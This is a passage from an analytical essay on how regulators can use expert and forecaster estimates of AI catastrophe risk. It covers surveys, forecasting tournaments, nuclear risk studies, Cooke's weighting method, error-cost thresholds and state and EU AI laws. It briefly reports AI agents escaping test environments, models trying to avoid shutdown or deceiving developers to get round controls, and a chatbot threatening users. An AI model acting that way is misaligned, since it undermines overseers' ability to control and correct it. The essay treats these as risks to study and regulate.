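Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so these outcomes can't be more likely from loss of control than from AI in general. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. No respondent contradicted herself, because different people answered each question. But Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have held similar views. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

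For the first question, the mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. A regulator who uses the mean in the expected-loss test will value a safety measure three times as highly as one who uses the median. The mean is the right choice if the regulator trusts every respondent equally, but the most alarmed respondents strongly influence it.

Only 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and Grace and colleagues warn that people who understand AI may have no special skill at forecasting. In the 2022 survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of beating humans at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey that date moved to 2047, but the median estimates of the probability of extinction stayed at 5 and 10 per cent. Perhaps respondents thought the date made little difference to the danger, or perhaps they chose round numbers to express a general level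 of worry.

The choice of respondents matters at least as much as the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, an audience at Harvard University gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a slightly altered version of the first question. People who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people in the field how much they agreed with statements about AI, but did not ask them for probabilities. The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a tool that its users can control, and tended to think that we can always turn it off. People in the second expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The first group knew less about safety research. Of all respondents,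 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

Field concludes that researchers should start by explaining such concepts better. That may help, but the survey can't show that ignorance makes people complacent, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could equally blame their worry on ignorance of engineering. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from one fellowship programme.

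### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, tried something more demanding than a survey. It brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters, to forecast threats to humanity from June to October. They worked alone and in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

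| Event caused by AI | 88 superforecasters | About 30 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left), by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Individual forecasts differ much more than the medians do. Among superforecasters who gave a probability above zero for extinction by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest.

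Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy is slow. For events after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' estimates. The 20 per cent of participants who did this best gave lower probabilities of extinction by 2100, with medians of 0.088 per cent among superforecasters and 0.24 per cent among AI experts.

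This is a weak reason to prefer the lower figures. The second median comes from only five experts. Many superforecasters have also spent years discussing forecasts together, and they did better at reciprocal scoring because they were good at predicting one another. That skill doesn't show that their own estimates of extinction risk are accurate.

Participants hardly changed their minds over four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, particularly on distant questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. Those most worried about AI gave extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

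In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for another eight weeks. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 began at 0.10 per cent and the concerned group's at 25 per cent, a 250-fold gap. The medians ended at 0.12 and 20 per cent, still about 170-fold apart.

The two groups understood each other's arguments well enough to summarise them, and both thought there was about a 90 per cent chance of powerful AI by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. They put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40 and 30 per cent respectively. Much of the 170-fold gap is therefore a disagreement about timing, which matters a great deal to a regulator deciding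 what to do this decade.

### Scoring the short-term forecasts

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability they had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
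|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Rapid improvement in language models explains all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. By Bayes' theorem, one such result would multiply the odds in favour of the experts' view of AI progress by about three, whereas four independent results would multiply them by about 65.

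Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of extinction risk. The results therefore give a regulator little reason to prefer 3 per cent to 0.38 per cent, or the reverse.

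Faster progress should still affect the superforecasters' figure, because they based it partly on an expectation of slow progress. In a survey after the tournament, Hadshar reports, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully replace human labour) would arrive by 2070. Under the same assumption, the experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent, which was still six times the superforecasters' median.

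Some worried forecasters have since done well on short-term questions. Three-quarters of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly right on tests related to AI research. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters in the same exercise underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Their record doesn't support their estimates of extinction-level risk, but it is a reason not to dismiss worried people as poor judges of AI.

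### Panels from 2025 and 2026

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In May and June 2026 the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers under two assumptions about progress up to 2030.

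| AI progress | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These conditional forecasts are more useful than a single p(doom), since an agency can watch which kind of progress occurs and adjust. But they don't show how dangerous AI would be without regulation. The median expert also saw an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, so the experts may have allowed for government action in their 10 per cent estimate.

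Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk over a five-year horizon. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. With practical safeguards in place, the experts put only five above 10 per cent.

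Few studies ask for estimates both with and without safeguards, which the expected-loss test requires. Saeri and colleagues did, but they defined catastrophe very broadly. Either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses would qualify. At the $13 million per life used earlier, a million deaths would be a loss of $13 trillion, 130 times the financial threshold. An expert thinking of an expensive cyberattack and another thinking of a pandemic could give the same probability.

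The results are also hard to reconcile with LEAP's. LEAP's experts saw no more than a one in four chance that, by 2031, AI would cause any event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The Delphi panel gave almost as high a probability to just one of its 24 risks. The panel's definition also included harms such as the collapse of democracy, which may explain part of the difference. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

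AI models' estimates vary far less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to Grace and colleagues' first question. The median answer was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. A regulator shouldn't count these as 241 independent estimates, because developers train the models on much of the same text, including people's published estimates.

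### How wording changes the answer

The largest known wording effect is the drop mentioned earlier in the public's median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI, from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The respondents were college graduates in a survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament. For the lower figure, researchers first showed them the odds of other events, such as 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn baby becoming US president, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X".

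Because the researchers changed the format and added examples at the same time, nobody can tell which change had more effect. Answering in percentages may lead people to give whole numbers, and seeing a list of remote events may lead them to give tiny fractions. Grace and colleagues think expertise might protect AI researchers from an effect this large, but wording also affected their own respondents' answers. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

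Researchers can misreport answers too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) first presented 23 per cent as experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the institute had asked them what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 20 per cent if she expected a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the text after a reader pointed this out.

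A regulator who commissions a survey should therefore ask the same question in at least two forms. If the median answers differ by a factor of a thousand, neither is a sound basis for a rule.

### What nuclear regulators learned

Nuclear regulators have relied on expert judgement about rare disasters for half a century. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400 and led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. There had been too few accidents to estimate their probability by counting them, so the study broke possible accidents into parts using event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safety system and traces it back to the valves, pumps and human mistakes that could cause it. The study used records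 of equipment failures where they existed and engineers' judgement where they didn't.

WASH-1400 estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

The team had to decide how often parts would fail together. Suppose two valves each fail once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million attempts. If the same fault always disables both, they fail together once in 1,000. In cases like this, the team took the geometric mean of the two extremes, about 1 in 32,000. This avoids Roy Meadow's mistake of assuming independence, but no fact about the valves shows that the geometric mean is the right estimate.

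In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's event trees and fault trees and wanted regulators to use such methods more. The group could not tell whether the estimate for a core melt was too high or too low, but was certain that the study understated the uncertainty. It criticised the data, the statistics and the treatment of failures with a common cause, and said the summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

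Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of danger, so its account of how accidents happen proved more useful than its estimate of the overall risk.

The commission tried again with NUREG-1150, a five-plant study published in 1990. This time it recruited panels of experts, trained them to express uncertainty as probabilities and gave them months to study the evidence. The experts discussed each question together, then gave their probabilities to interviewers separately. The analysts weighted every expert equally and published the reasoning. For accidents that began inside the Surry plant in Virginia, their mean estimate of the yearly chance of core damage was about 1 in 25,000, with a range from roughly 1 in 150,000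 to 1 in 8,000.

Actual meltdowns provide a rough check on such figures. Five large power reactors have melted down in some 20,000 reactor-years worldwide: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, although these reactors differed from the ones in the American studies. The same tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, the kind of common cause that worried Lewis's group.

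AI regulators could copy the panels, training and published reasoning, but not yet the fault trees. Engineers can list a reactor's parts and measure how often they fail, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways an AI system might escape control.

### Cooke's method

NUREG-1150 treated all its experts as equally reliable. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to weight experts by performance. Each expert answers test questions whose answers the analysts know but the experts don't. For each question she gives three numbers: one that she thinks the true value has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, one with a 50 per cent chance, and one with a 95 per cent chance.

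If an expert is well calibrated, about 5 per cent of the true answers will fall below her low figures, 45 per cent between her low and middle figures, 45 per cent between her middle and high figures, and 5 per cent above her high figures.

| Where the true answer fell | Perfect calibration | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low figure | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Between low and middle | 9 | 8 | 6 |
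| Between middle and high | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Above the high figure | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Ben is overconfident, since seven of the 20 answers fell outside his ranges and only two should have. To measure this, let *s* be the share of answers in each row, *p* the share expected under perfect calibration and *N* the number of questions. The analyst calculates:

**D = 2N × the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four rows**

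*D* is about 1.8 for Anna and 9.3 for Ben. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least that large by chance. The standard approximation, a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, gives scores of 0.62 for Anna and 0.026 for Ben.

Cooke multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher when the expert gives narrower ranges. Suppose Anna's information score is 1 and Ben's is 2. Their products are 0.62 and about 0.05, so Anna gets 92 per cent of the weight and Ben gets 8 per cent, despite his narrower ranges, because he is wrong so often.

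Now an agency asks them how likely it is that AI agents will escape from test environments more than 50 times next year. Anna says 10 per cent and Ben says 60. The combined estimate is 35 per cent with equal weights and 14 per cent with Cooke's weights. Analysts often drop experts who score below a cut-off, and dropping Ben would leave Anna's estimate of 10 per cent.

Scientists have used the method for many purposes, including advising the authorities about the volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested it on 33 studies. They calculated the experts' weights from four-fifths of the test questions in each study and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, where the score was calibration multiplied by information.

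Most of that advantage came from narrower ranges. On the questions held back, the performance-weighted forecasts were somewhat less well calibrated than forecasts with equal weights. A company choosing how much stock to order may like narrower ranges even with somewhat worse calibration, but a regulator who fears an unprecedented disaster may prefer a wide range that contains the truth. Cooke was also testing his own method, and the decision analyst Robert Clemen had found a weaker advantage in an earlier check.

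### Test questions for AI catastrophe

Cooke's method needs test questions that call for the same kind of judgement as the question of interest. For volcanoes, scientists can use past eruptions. For AI, an agency could ask a company for unpublished results, such as the share of trials in which a new model tried to avoid being shut down, and have outside experts predict them. It could also use forecasts whose outcomes will soon be known. For example, LEAP's median expert expects Americans to report $50 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2028 if AI progress is rapid and $35 billion if it is slow.

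Neither question is closely related to extinction. They test whether someone understands present AI systems and how criminals use them, but not whether she can judge what a far more capable system would do or how governments would respond. The tournament's results are discouraging because, if accuracy on short-term questions has no correlation with views on extinction, weighting experts by accuracy won't move the combined estimate in any predictable direction.

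The sceptics and concerned participants who debated for eight weeks also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent testing group would conclude that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

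Test questions are a disappointing way to settle p(doom), but some could be very useful for smaller decisions. An expert who is good at predicting AI escapes from test environments deserves some trust about which safeguards will prevent the next escape.

### From test results to estimates of harm

Some researchers have begun to build something like fault trees for particular misuses of AI. For cyberattacks, a simple version is:

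**Expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts by each × chance of success × damage per success**

Suppose 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success does $3 million of damage. The expected damage is $60 million a year. If experts judge from a new model's test results that it would raise the success rate to 3 per cent, their estimate of the damage rises by $30 million a year. In a 2025 pilot for SaferAI, a French non-profit, Malcolm Murray and colleagues asked experts to make this kind of judgement from results on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks for AI models.

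People can compare each input with records of real attacks, which is much better than asking for p(doom). But errors multiply, so if each of the four inputs is double its true value, the total is 16 times too high. The model also covers only attacks that somebody has thought of.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) tries to deal with disasters that nobody has thought of. It proposes that one team regularly write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes, while insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. The results would then guide the next round of scenarios. In the paper's simplest model, disasters occur randomly at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size.

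Their precedent is an exercise for American terrorism insurers. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and insurers have to estimate their losses. They can do this because they know which buildings they insure. The insurers don't have to estimate how likely the bomb is, though, so the exercise is a precedent only for estimating losses.

Carpenter and colleagues expect detailed scenarios to limit excessive pessimism as well as complacency, since underwriters would have to give each implausible story a suitably small probability. Detailed scenarios could instead increase pessimism, because each added detail often makes a story easier to believe even though it makes the story less probable, as with the survey question that named loss of control. An agency could test for this by giving some underwriters a full story and others a one-line version, then comparing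 their estimates.

Experts can also judge the measures that governments might take. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes a Delphi study run for the research organisation RAND in early 2025, in which 24 US-based experts rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds. They thought the most promising were voluntary safety standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions among the least promising. They had little confidence in most of the 11 measures, and became more doubtful about feasibility as the study went on.

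This comes closer to what a regulator needs than another estimate of p(doom), but the panel was small, and its ratings partly reflected what the experts thought American politicians would accept. A measure that Congress is unlikely to pass might still work very well if enacted. An agency should therefore ask experts separately how much of the risk each measure would remove once in force and whether anyone would adopt it.

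## How much probability each kind of regulation needs

An agency that has collected experts' estimates must still decide how high a probability would justify acting, and the answer depends on the action it is considering. American law already sets different standards of evidence for different actions. A police officer with reasonable suspicion may briefly stop someone in the street, but needs probable cause, a stronger ground, to make an arrest. In most civil cases, a claimant wins by showing that her claim is more likely than not to be true. Judges demand "clear and convincing" evidence for some graver findings, such as fraud, and a jury may convict only if it has no reasonable doubt. Courts have mostly avoided attaching numbers to these standards, but the standards rise with the harm a mistake would do. A needless street stop delays an innocent person for a few minutes, while a wrongful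 conviction can put her in prison for years.

### The error-cost formula

In 1968 the law professor John Kaplan derived the standard of proof from the costs of the two possible mistakes. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, a set of lecture notes, gives his reasoning. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant is guilty, and suppose that a wrongful acquittal is *R* times as bad as a wrongful conviction. Acquitting risks the first mistake with probability *p*, and convicting risks the second with probability 1 − *p*. Convicting therefore has the lower expected cost when *p* × *R* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is the same as:

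**p > 1/(1 + R)**

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *R* is 1 and the threshold is 50 per cent, as in most civil cases. The eighteenth-century English judge William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If he meant that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, *R* is 0.1 and the threshold for conviction is about 91 per cent.

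A jury that followed the formula would convict a dangerous repeat offender on weaker evidence than someone who will never offend again, because freeing the repeat offender does more harm. According to the MIT notes, Kaplan was inconsistent on this point, because he approved of hiding defendants' criminal records from jurors but wanted jurors to know about mandatory sentences. A regulator can avoid this unfairness by setting a threshold for each measure and applying it to every company the measure covers.

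Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test*, used the same reasoning for chemical hazards. He imagined an anti-nausea drug that brings pregnant women $300 million of benefits but may cause $1 billion of harm through birth defects. Withdrawing a harmless drug loses the $300 million of benefits. Leaving a harmful one on sale costs $700 million, the harm minus the benefits. *R* is therefore 7/3, and the regulator should withdraw the drug if it is more than 30 per cent likely to be harmful.

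Page then supposed that a regulator had to decide on 1,000 such drugs. On the evidence, 300 have a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, 500 have a 40 per cent chance and 200 have an 80 per cent chance. A regulator using the 30 per cent threshold withdraws 700 drugs, of which 340 are harmless, and leaves 30 harmful ones on sale. She makes about 11 needless withdrawals for every harmful drug she misses, even though all her probabilities are accurate. The thresholds that suit AI catastrophe are much lower, so nearly every precaution would turn out to be needless, but that alone would not show that the regulator had chosen badly.

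Page also found a flaw in asking whether a risk is "more likely than not" above the threshold. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the true risk is 0.01 per cent and a 40 per cent chance that it is 5 per cent. Its average estimate is about 2 per cent. If the threshold is 1 per cent, the agency should act, but under this test it would not, because the risk is more likely than not below the threshold. Agencies that use the test will be too lax when a harm is improbable but very severe. Justice Stevens's version of the *Benzene* test has the same weakness.

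### Thresholds for AI rules

Assume for now that any measure a government takes would prevent the catastrophe completely. If failing to prevent a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as imposing a needless disclosure rule, the probability threshold for requiring disclosure is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. If it is 100 times as bad as imposing needless testing, the threshold for testing is about 1 per cent. If it is 20 times as bad as needlessly halting AI development, the threshold for a halt is 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent.

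The table applies these thresholds to estimates from earlier sections. The estimates cover different events and periods, so the comparison is rough.

| Estimate | Disclosure (0.1%) | Testing (1%) | Halt (4.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01%: extinction, attributed to LeCun | No | No | No |
| 0.38%: extinction by 2100, superforecasters in 2022 | Yes | No | No |
| 3%: extinction by 2100, AI experts in 2022 | Yes | Yes | No |
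| 5%: extinction or similar disempowerment, AI researchers in 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Over 10%: all humans killed within ten years, Hubinger in 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of the widest disagreements about the probability of catastrophe do not affect which measures are justified. Hubinger's 10 per cent and Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent both justify every measure in the table. The superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates differ by a factor of eight, but this affects only the decision about testing. However, the small difference between 3 and 5 per cent determines whether to halt the whole industry. This makes it hard to justify a halt with a survey, because a change of wording in the 2023 survey moved the median from 5 to 10 per cent.

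### When a measure only partly works

No measure is certain to work. Count the cost of the measure as 1. A missed catastrophe then costs 1 + *R*, because the government that failed to act at least saved the cost of acting. If the measure removes a share *r* of the risk, it saves *p* × *r* × (1 + *R*) on average, and it is worthwhile when:

**p > 1/(r × (1 + R))**

This is the expected-loss test rearranged to show the lowest probability that justifies a measure.

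| Share of the risk removed | Disclosure (*R* = 1,000) | Halt (*R* = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 48% |
| 1% | 10% | No probability is high enough |

Two officials who both accept Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent can still disagree about a halt. One thinks it would remove 80 per cent of the risk, so her threshold is 6 per cent and she supports it. The other expects developers abroad to carry on and thinks a halt would remove only 30 per cent, so his threshold is 16 per cent and he opposes it. More surveys about extinction would not settle their disagreement, which is about how much risk a halt would remove.

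Disclosure rules can be worthwhile even at a low probability of catastrophe, although publishing a safety plan removes little risk by itself. In the earlier worked example, the deaths of all Americans counted as a loss of $4.42 quadrillion. A ratio of 1,000 would therefore put the cost of disclosure at more than $4 trillion, which is far too high. A rule that cost $1 billion and removed only a thousandth of the risk would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.023 per cent.

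### Who decides how bad each mistake is

Researchers can investigate *p* and *r*, but they cannot find *R* by experiment. Choosing it means weighing the lives a catastrophe would take against the medicines, income and freedom that people would lose under a needless rule. A patient whose illness AI might cure has reason to choose a lower *R* than a healthy person of the same age, and anyone who counts future generations will choose a much higher one. Two officials who agree that the risk is 5 per cent and think a halt would work will still disagree about whether to impose it if the first sets *R* at 20 and the second at 10, because the second official's threshold is about 9 per cent.

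These are political judgements, and elected legislators should make them because voters can remove legislators who judge badly. AI experts have no special authority over how much a society should give up for safety. A researcher who says that a 10 per cent risk "justifies" a ban is offering her own *R* along with her forecast. Legislators rarely state a ratio, but they partly reveal it when they decide which duties to impose and what evidence will trigger them.

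### What the laws require

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a large AI model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his demand for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". In the same veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. California enacted a law along those lines, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 imposes much lighter duties than SB 1047, so justifying it takes much less evidence of danger.

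The law's text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition specifies no probability, and it covers harms far smaller than extinction, for which ordinary evidence about hacking and weapons is more useful than anyone's p(doom).

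The law applies without proof that such a risk exists. Its main duties fall on developers with revenues above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, but the company chooses the thresholds.

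New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and its amendments the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says the act now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law. An earlier version came closer to a probability test because it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If judges had read "probable" as more likely than not, that version would not have covered a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

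Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two. From 2028, large developers must pay an independent auditor to check each year that they comply. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

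The European Union goes further. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, according to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), and developers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can comply by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers these risks, requires a developer to estimate the probability and severity of each one, using either numbers or words such as "unlikely". The developer must also set criteria for acceptable risk, usually measurable tiers of model ability, and add a safety margin for mistakes such as weak tests. It may develop, release or use the model only if the risks meet those criteria.

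| Law | Probability required | Who assesses the risk | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None | The developer | Publish a framework and risk summaries, report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | None | The developer | Much the same, to a new state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | The developer | Much the same, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code | An estimate in numbers or words, with no legal maximum | The developer | Hold back a model until its risks are acceptable |

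The European code therefore lets the developer estimate *p* and, in effect, choose *R* as well. This is a poor arrangement because a company bears all the losses from delaying its own model but would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Georgetown University's CSET explains that the developer has to compare its estimates with criteria it set beforehand. This at least makes the criteria harder to relax once a valuable model is ready. Developers must also explain to the Commission's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. The code's effectiveness will depend on whether that office rejects weak explanations.

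### Evidence before burdens

Newsom's veto was part of a wider argument about how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI. While he was considering SB 1047, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also proposed a blueprint that would set out in advance how policy should respond to possible discoveries about AI.

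Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence can stop governments from ever getting the evidence. Companies hold much of it and publish what suits them. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Researchers also neglect harms that are hard to measure, and nobody can observe an unprecedented harm before it happens. Casper and colleagues compare the demand for more proof with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s. They also complain that five of the 17 researchers had undisclosed ties to industry. Those ties are a reason to read the statement carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

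Their main proposal is to separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once. They list 15 process rules, including registering models, reporting incidents and documenting how to shut a system down.

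The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, since Bommasani's group demanded strong evidence only for highly committal policies and also called for more transparency. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* describes a 2025 follow-up in which a larger group, again led by Bommasani, recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. The larger group also acknowledged that tobacco and oil companies had exploited scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. Narayanan, the critic of p(doom), belonged to both groups.

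A "high evidentiary standard" could mean that the harm must be probable or that the estimate of its probability must be well supported. The error-cost formula gives no reason to insist that a catastrophe be probable before acting. But a poorly supported estimate is a good reason to delay an expensive measure if better evidence will arrive in time. Casper and colleagues call their 15 measures "risk-agnostic", but the measures still depend on a belief that AI may be dangerous. Nobody would require developers of spreadsheet software to register with the government, for example. Still, even a very low probability of catastrophe is enough to justify the cheapest of the measures.

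### Rules that produce evidence

A reporting rule can be valuable even if it prevents no accidents itself, because the reports may change a regulator's decision. Suppose a regulator puts the risk of catastrophe at 3 per cent and would halt development at 4.8 per cent. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a year of incident reports will show the risk to be 12 per cent, and an 80 per cent chance that they will show it to be 0.75 per cent. Assume that a halt would work, and that the loss from a halt is 1 and the loss from a catastrophe is 21. At a risk of 12 per cent, halting avoids an expected loss of 2.52 and causes a loss of 1, for a net gain of 1.52. She has a one in five chance of making that gain, so the reports are worth about 0.3, or nearly a third of the loss from a halt. They would be worth nothing to her if no possible report could change her decision.

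Regulators may learn less than they need from California's incident reports. Under the state's SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, that can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents might therefore not have qualified. Regulators would learn most from near misses, because they are more common than disasters and happen earlier. The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised totals. Outside researchers will struggle to calculate how often models escape, particularly as nobody has to report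 the runs in which nothing went wrong.

Compulsory records correct companies' incentive to avoid writing down possible flaws in their products. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer describes a possible design flaw in an email, an opposing lawyer may later use it in court. A company that follows such advice will know less about its own products. The European code tries to reassure developers by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

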